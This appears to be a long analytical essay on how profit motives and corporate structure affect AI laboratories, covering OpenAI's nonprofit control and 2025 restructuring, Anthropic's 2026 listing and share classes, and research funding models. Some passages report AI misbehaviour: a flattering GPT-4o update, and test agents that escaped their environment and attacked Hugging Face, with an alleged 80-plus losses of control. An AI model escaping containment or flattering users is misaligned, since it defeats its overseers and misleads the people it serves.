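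Advertising changes what a company gains from a conversation. A subscriber pays the same fee however long the chat lasts, and a longer chat costs more to serve. A user who sees advertisements can bring in more money by staying longer. Anthropic sells no advertising, but it charges most customers by use, so it also earns more when they use its models more. However, a business sees the bill and can complain if an agent wastes its money, while a person chatting for free may not notice that a model is prolonging the conversation.

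In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company released the update because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. It withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT didn't carry advertising until ten months later, so advertisers can't have caused the problem. The episode shows how a model can get worse when a company trains it to win users' approval and then relies on that approval when deciding whether to release it.

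Customers also compete with researchers for chips. When ChatGPT's new image generator became unexpectedly popular in March 2025, OpenAI moved compute from research to serving users, according to its president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic dealt with its shortage in 2026 by paying more for additional capacity. A laboratory with plenty of money can therefore protect its research from a sudden rise in demand, but a poorer one has to choose between its researchers and its customers. Safety research would be easy to cut because customers wouldn't notice for a while, though neither example shows whether safety researchers lost any compute.

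A laboratory that sells its models has reason to publish less. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its business on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, with a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI.

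Fear of misuse may explain some of this secrecy, but outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory withheld a paper because it was dangerous or commercially valuable. Laboratories do still publish a lot of safety research, which usually reveals less to competitors. The hardest cases are discoveries that make models both safer and more useful, because other developers need these most and a company has the most to gain from keeping them secret.

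## Could OpenAI's nonprofit keep control once the laboratory needed investors?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no investors to repay. Its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, described a goal of developing AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Eleven years later it is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the nonprofit still has legal control. The nonprofit's board has openly used that control against the company's chief executive only once, unsuccessfully, in November 2023.

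### From donations to capped profit

The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave about $130.5 million, or 13% of that, by OpenAI's later count. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018. The full $1 billion would have covered only about ten weeks of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute.

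In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in compute and hiring, and that no existing legal form let it raise the money while keeping its mission. Hiring was a problem because Google and Facebook, unlike a nonprofit, could offer researchers shares. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

OpenAI called the new arrangement capped profit. Investors in the first round could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would have returned $5 billion without the cap, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

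A cap of 100 times the investment makes no difference to an investor who hopes to make 20 times, and who wants fast growth as much as any other shareholder does. The cap only weakens the motive to gamble on returns above it. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of returning 100 times the investment, and a riskier one has a 1% chance of returning 2,000 times. Without the cap, the riskier plan is worth twice as much on average (20 times the investment against 10), but with the cap it is worth only a tenth as much (1 against 10).

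The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would take it from 100 times to about 620 times after ten years.

The nonprofit's control was supposed to protect the mission more directly. Its board governed the subsidiary, and only a minority of directors could own a stake in it. OpenAI also warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

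### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by then, but it had no vote on the board and heard the news minutes before the public.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

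The board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and no court overturned its decision. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its models, so it could have hired the staff and continued much of the work. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. If the board had held out, it would have controlled an organisation with almost no staff. OpenAI had created both pressures by taking investment and paying staff in equity.

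The staff revolted partly over money, but also because many of them admired Altman and the board told them almost nothing about why it had dismissed him. If the board had explained its decision, fewer of them might have turned against it.

It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. Gioino describes safety concerns as part of the reported motive. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The episode is strong evidence that employees and a large investor can defeat a board with full legal control, but because the motive is disputed, it is poor evidence about what happens when safety and profit conflict.

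### The 2025 restructuring

Investors then pushed OpenAI to become an ordinary company. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its business an independent public benefit corporation and turn the nonprofit into a separate charity for health, education and science. The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, did not object. Attorneys general supervise charities and represent their beneficiaries, who can't all go to court. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG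 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

After negotiations with both offices, OpenAI dropped that plan and completed a different one on 28 October 2025. The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most valuable work better than people.

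| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the company | None | Appoints directors, can veto on safety |
| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 2% | Reportedly 9–19% | 26% |
| Profits above the cap | Go to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit governs any AGI | Yes | No | No |

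The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All of them now own ordinary shares with no limit on the return.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Microsoft also kept its access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, until 2032. Under the earlier deal, OpenAI could have ended that access by declaring that it had built AGI, which in principle let the nonprofit keep AGI off the market if selling it seemed unwise. OpenAI gave up that option and promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its first claim to supply OpenAI's compute.

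The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. The most important for safety are these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can dismiss them.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
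- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second Foundation director had to stay off it too.
- The company must follow OpenAI's 2018 charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a careful, like-minded project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

The charter's promise is an unusual answer to race dynamics, but Not For Private Gain points out that it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation and so doesn't legally bind it. The mission is also vague. OpenAI now states it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and no longer includes the word "safely". The nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that this would make it hard to hold the boards to account for safety.

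Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI leaves this out of its public description of the structure. The power is a weak threat to the Foundation's control for now. At the October 2025 stakes, and assuming one vote per share, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their combined votes to overrule the Foundation, which they couldn't reach without Microsoft. If they did remove directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

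### Was the charity underpaid?

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defended the deal as a way to make the nonprofit rich before AGI arrives. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the Foundation's shares become more valuable as the company succeeds, and that the Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. OpenAI's lawyers later argued in court that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

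Critics reply that the nonprofit already owned something more valuable, the right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. Mowshowitz argued that fair compensation for that right would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the caps to settle this, but an invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the caps would have taken effect once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion in total, with the nonprofit receiving 2% of that trillion and everything beyond it.

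| Total OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms (26%) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | about $320 billion | about $340 billion |
| $5 trillion | about $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit gains from the new terms unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.3 trillion. The deal should therefore appeal to someone who expects OpenAI to be an ordinary successful company, but anyone who believes OpenAI's own predictions about AGI should think the charity sold for far too little. The yearly increase in the caps weakens the critics' case, because OpenAI would have had to pay out more each year before the nonprofit began collecting everything.

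The example leaves out the Foundation's warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The Foundation gets these shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but hasn't said how many shares are involved, so outsiders can't value the warrant.

*Not For Private Gain* warns that the warrant could give the Foundation, which is supposed to decide when to halt a release, a reason to prefer speed to caution. The warrant's value depends on the share price in 2040, so it offers little reward for hurrying any single model. The larger conflict of interest is that nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, which could fall whenever its committee stops a release.

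Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and others, claiming that they had turned a charity he had funded into a business to enrich themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

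On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out. No court has decided whether OpenAI wronged the charity. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", which overstates the result. Musk said he would appeal.

### A year under the new conditions

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 provisions of its agreements with the attorneys general. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliant on eight, for which there was little public evidence either way. It found potential breaches of three provisions and partial compliance with one, on protecting teenagers, and it left the other three undecided.

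The most encouraging evidence came from the Musk trial, where Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had delayed others by asking for more information, and Kolter said that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long. Still, the committee has used its power without a revolt, probably because delaying a model threatens far less of the staff's and investors' money than dismissing the chief executive does.

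The worst news came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Around 700 agents took part. In late June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

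A veto over releases would not have prevented this, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The committee is also supposed to oversee how the company develops them, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain therefore says that the duty to consider only the mission may have been breached. That is a reasonable suspicion, but careless engineers could have caused the same accident at a laboratory with no shareholders.

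The coalition's complaint about resources is easier to check. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. Even the Foundation's grants are small for its size. It planned to spend at least $1 billion over a year, about 0.5% of a stake then worth close to $200 billion.

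The boards also overlap. At the time of the assessment, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation added a second, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. He also joined the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. But Christiano has spent years warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, so he is a stronger choice than the agreement required.

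Some directors have business interests that make it harder for them to be independent. According to the same review, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. An "independent" director can't work for OpenAI, but the company's board decides whether any other connection matters.

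In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta raises the external cost problem when he argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI replies that it has published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

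The lawsuit shows that an attorney general will act against OpenAI when something goes badly wrong. But he acted four months after the attack, and the Foundation was meant to prevent such incidents from inside.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Not For Private Gain expresses concern that the Foundation is too weak. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter have nearly the opposite worry, that directors who can override investors may do great damage and still fail to protect the mission. Their 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compares OpenAI with the ice cream company.

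When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The board's members chose their own successors, so Unilever couldn't easily remove them. In 2021 they announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Gioino reports that several American states sold Unilever investments in protest, and that Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to the brand there, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

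Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors thought Altman couldn't be trusted to lead a safe laboratory, but in the end he was still in charge, they were off the board and several safety researchers had left. Fried doesn't think the 2025 restructuring fixed this, because a future board could be as rash as the old one.

The comparison is useful but rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and the third, Anthropic, hasn't faced a serious conflict yet. Unilever's shares also fell for other reasons, including an unpopular attempt in January 2022 to buy part of the drug company GSK. A broader definition would include successful examples such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which owns about 28% of the Danish drug company's shares but controls about 77% of the votes. The company has been on the stock market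 for decades. But the foundation's purposes include giving the business a stable basis, so it has less reason to fight other shareholders than a foundation that may need to halt the company's main product.

### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI confirmed on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). It hasn't set a date. Later that month, The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn* reported that Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation and had rejected an earlier listing at a lower one. His advisers also pointed to volatile markets and the weak performance of SpaceX's shares after its IPO, according to The Decoder. OpenAI is now seeking private investment at a valuation above $1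 trillion, so price may no longer be the obstacle.

An IPO would not automatically end the Foundation's control. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, or to change its charter to the Foundation's disadvantage. The Foundation must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to reduce its own rights. But most of the people who would give that approval also sit on the company's board. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

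Issuing new shares would weaken the Foundation's control even if the agreement stayed the same. If its stake fell from 26% to 15%, the other shareholders would need about 78% of their combined votes to dismiss a director, down from 90%.

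## Can Anthropic put safety first with public shareholders?

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI. Its share structure keeps buyers from gaining control however many shares it issues, whereas selling new shares could weaken the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI. Seven founders and a small group of trustees control Anthropic, so whether the company puts safety first depends mostly on them.

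### The listing

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. The banks handling the sale then bought another 147 million, bringing the total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC together paid another $26 billion for non-voting shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers. After fees and about $2 billion for the existing shareholders, Anthropic kept roughly $117 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That is more than four fifths of all the money it had raised up to June.

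Of the $26 billion, about $10 billion came from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD. Both companies had already agreed to provide money to Anthropic if it met certain conditions, and each purchase reduced the buyer's commitment by the same amount. Anthropic benefited by getting this money at once, without having to meet the conditions.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). That was 34% above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). On 20 November the shares fell almost to $83 before closing at $88.91. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, so the fall from the first trade to that close took about $400 billion off its market value in two days.

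The money from the listing makes a pause easier to afford. Anthropic could now pay its compute bills for about two and a half years without any sales, up from 20 months. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the company was now in a stronger financial position and would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

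### Five kinds of share

The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of stock. General votes cover matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of three of the seven directors.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
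| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

If an investor bought 10% of all Class A shares, which would cost more than $100 billion at the closing price on 20 November, they would get 10% of 49.9%, or 4.99%, of general votes. They would have no say over the four directors that the trust elects. Even if every other Class A shareholder voted the same way as the investor, the founders could outvote them all with their single share.

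There is one exception. If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The investor's 4.99% would then count as a full 10%, and public shareholders could decide the matter.

Outside investors had slightly more power before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) explains that holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors. Common shareholders elected two and the trust elected four. The founders' share now decides all three seats outside the trust's control. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company planned to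 give the founders extra votes for the first time to protect its leaders from shareholder pressure.

Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. These shares generally convert to Class A if the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, which would spread the 49.9% over more shares without increasing it.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms. Shareholders could therefore replace only some of their directors in any one year. The trust would still elect a majority of the board.

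### What can the trustees do?

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help directors balance profit against the public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They own no Anthropic shares, serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote.

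Four of the five seats had trustees at the time of the October filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs CNAS, the think tank that compared AI with nuclear power.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

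Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That seems right, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety research. They may be good at noticing when executives are hiding something or treating a risk carelessly, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous.

The trustees also have little direct power. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and choose and remove directors. According to loops, Anthropic must also warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of an October Wall Street Journal article,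 goes further, reporting that the trust could block important decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

If the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider too dangerous, they can ask their four directors to stop it. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, and the new directors can then give orders to the chief executive. This could work for a decision that takes months, but Anthropic might release the model before the trustees find replacements.

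It also isn't clear that the directors would get to decide on releases. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen an explicit rule giving the board the final say over them. OpenAI's safety committee has fewer formal rights over directors, but the company's written agreement with California allows the committee to halt a release.

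The trust has also been slow to use the power it does have. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by early October it hadn't appointed a replacement, according to loops. That left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. If all three had opposed Amodei, the chief executive, on a safety question and the others had backed him, the charter then in force would usually have let him break the tie. There is no sign that such a vote took place, but trustees who expected a conflict would presumably have filled the seat sooner.

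The founders also have some influence over who oversees them. They helped select the first trustees. The trustees must now notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, and Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such committees, but they exempt companies where one shareholder controls the board. The trustees don't need the committee's approval, so they can still appoint someone the founders dislike.

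### Who can dissolve the trust?

The trust's original design let shareholders overrule the trustees. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's outside lawyers, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers. The required majority would rise over time as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that outsiders didn't know the threshold, so investors might have been able to cancel the trust fairly easily.

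Reports still differ on the threshold for overruling the trust. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives 75% of voting power for the period before November 2025, with a second route through majorities of the founders and preferred stockholders. Another reported figure is 85%, which could be a later step in the same rising scale. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. According to NPR, which gives the most specific account of the rule since the listing, all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders must approve.

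The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, and NPR estimates that employees hold $232 billion of equity. Founders and employees together probably hold between a fifth and a little over a third of Class A votes, depending on whether the employees' total includes the founders and how much of the stock carries voting rights yet.

| Possible rule | What the founders would need besides their own agreement |
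|---|---|
| 85% of all general votes | About 70% of Class A votes |
| Majority of Class A votes | More than 50% of Class A votes |
| Majority of all general votes, including Class F | Nothing more |

Under the 85% rule, the founders and staff would have to persuade at least half of the other Class A shareholders. If the rule required only a simple majority of Class A, they would need far fewer, and many small shareholders never vote. If the Class F share counts towards the majority, the founders' agreement provides 50.1%, and the shareholder vote is a formality. Employees' Class E shares might also count, since they carry votes on a few special matters. That would explain why Mowshowitz and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor quoted by NPR, both name employees as the founders' allies.

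According to NPR, outside investors can't dissolve the trust alone under any of these readings, and any one founder can block its dissolution by refusing to agree. But the seven founders have worked together for years and may well agree, most likely because of a serious dispute with the trustees. Tallarita gives the example of a fight over whether to delay an advanced model for a few months of further tests.

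The public benefit purpose would remain even without the trust. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone who didn't share the mission acquired the Class T share. But those provisions come from public benefit corporation law, which is a weak constraint by itself.

### What does the law require of directors?

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to weigh profit against its effects on other people and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

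Delaware's corporate statute makes this balancing duty easy to meet. A director's decision must be informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A court would probably accept a board's decision to delay a model for a year to run more tests, or to release it after a month because the tests looked good. Since 2020 the statute has also provided that owning shares doesn't, by itself, give a director a conflict of interest in this balancing.

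Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to people who merely have an interest in that benefit, so someone who fears an AI disaster can't use them to ask a court to make Anthropic more careful. People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary liability law.

The listing made it far easier for shareholders to bring such a case. In a private PBC they need at least 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. In a listed one they need 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less, and $2 million was about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the closing price on 20 November. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an average of about $44 million each, so many could qualify. A safety researcher could in principle sue the company for neglecting its mission, but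 a hedge fund could sue it for neglecting profit. Both would probably lose, because the legal standard is generous to directors, but a lawsuit might still force the company to reveal embarrassing documents.

The trust has a similar problem, because the people who can enforce its agreement are the ones whose decisions the trustees are supposed to check. Its outside lawyers wrote that these are the company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders. Because no charity controls Anthropic, it lacks the outside enforcement that OpenAI's mission gets from attorneys general, who supervise charities.

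A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it can largely choose its own measures. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes experts who criticize Anthropic's filing on this point. The legal form mainly protects directors who want to spend money on safety and does little to make reluctant directors do so.

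### What does a listing do to research?

The best evidence on how going public changes research comes from patents. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and completed it with those that filed in the same period but withdrew. It made this comparison because companies often go public after a breakthrough, so their research might get worse afterwards even if going public had no effect.

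Even this comparison could mislead, because a company might withdraw after discovering that its technology didn't work. To avoid the problem, Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq stock index in the two months after each filing. A falling market persuades some companies to withdraw, but two bad months should have little direct effect on the quality of one company's research years later. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

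completed IPO = γ × Nasdaq return after filing + other factors + error

later patent quality = β × predicted IPO completion + other factors + error

The first step predicts whether a company will list, partly from chance market conditions. The second step uses that prediction, so β measures the effect of listing on companies whose decision depended on those conditions.

Bernstein measured the quality of a company's patents by how often later patents cited them, compared with other patents of the same age and field. Companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but the quality fell by roughly 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from others.

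Founder control might reduce the damage. Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders. This suggests that the decline comes partly from managers choosing safe, conventional projects to please the market. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela chairs the board, and shareholders can't remove either against the founders' wishes.

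But extra votes for founders can't stop employees from leaving once they can sell their shares. NPR reports that Anthropic's ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, or about $4 million for someone with an average stake. If safety researchers behave like the inventors Bernstein studied, Anthropic could lose many of its best ones without any interference from shareholders.

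The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class lagged by 2.4 points, Lichtenberg reports. Strong returns for investors aren't evidence of better research or greater safety, though such figures are sometimes used to defend founder control. The founders of unusually promising companies may also find it easier to demand extra votes, in which case the votes didn't cause the returns.

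Bernstein's results need similar caution. The companies he studied were much smaller than Anthropic, and patents are a poor measure of research that a laboratory keeps secret or publishes for free. His study also didn't measure precautions directly. A more conventional research programme could even be safer if the bold projects it replaced were dangerous.

### Does protection from shareholders protect the mission?

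Anthropic's defenders can point to choices that ordinary shareholders might resist. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the founders, in a letter with the prospectus, promised to keep Claude free of advertising and to retain the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Their example was a model they had at first held back from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. A fund that disliked such a decision could sell its shares, but it couldn't vote the founders out.

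This is an advantage over an ordinary listed company. It also avoids one of OpenAI's weaknesses, since Anthropic can keep issuing shares without reducing the founders' general voting power or the trust's board majority. The structure protects Anthropic from impatient investors about as well as any company structure could.

However, public shareholders aren't necessarily the people most tempted to take risks. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies had more reason to pay for precautions than a founder did. Each Anthropic founder has more than $20 billion in one company, and each lost about $5.4 billion on paper between the first trade and the close on 20 November. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their potential personal gain, but a founder who wants the money for charity still has a reason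 to want the share price to rise.

The case for founder control depends on the founders caring about safety for reasons other than money. There is decent evidence that they do, including the pledge and their willingness to hold back a model. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Relying on the founders is the same kind of gamble, and they have more power and are harder to replace.

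Employees could matter as much as the founders. OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 because nearly all the staff, who were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, threatened to leave. Anthropic's staff now own shares worth far more than all of OpenAI was then. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a safety dispute, loyalty and money would both give employees reason to side with him. But someone who already has $44 million can afford to resign on principle, and many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worried about AI.

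Suppliers have influence over Anthropic that doesn't depend on votes. Zinner notes that their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to push Anthropic towards faster releases. With $117 billion of new money, Anthropic is in a better position to resist such pressure than it was in October.

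The trustees are the only people who control board seats without having money at stake, so it is odd that they have so little say over the most important decisions. Anthropic could give them more say without giving investors more power. It could grant them a written right to delay a release for a fixed period while they consult outside experts, and require their consent to dissolve the trust.

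## Can a laboratory avoid depending on its own revenue?

Anthropic's founders can outvote impatient shareholders, but they still need customers to pay for the next model. A laboratory could avoid that need if someone else funded it for long enough. Bell Labs and DeepMind had rich parent companies. Safe Superintelligence found investors who agreed to wait for a return, while LawZero, the Allen Institute for AI and DeepSeek started with donations or a founder's fortune.

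### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

For much of the twentieth century AT&T ran most of the American telephone network. It set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925, together with its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. Regulators let AT&T keep its monopoly but controlled its prices. In simplified form, they allowed it to collect

revenue = operating costs + allowed rate of return × capital invested.

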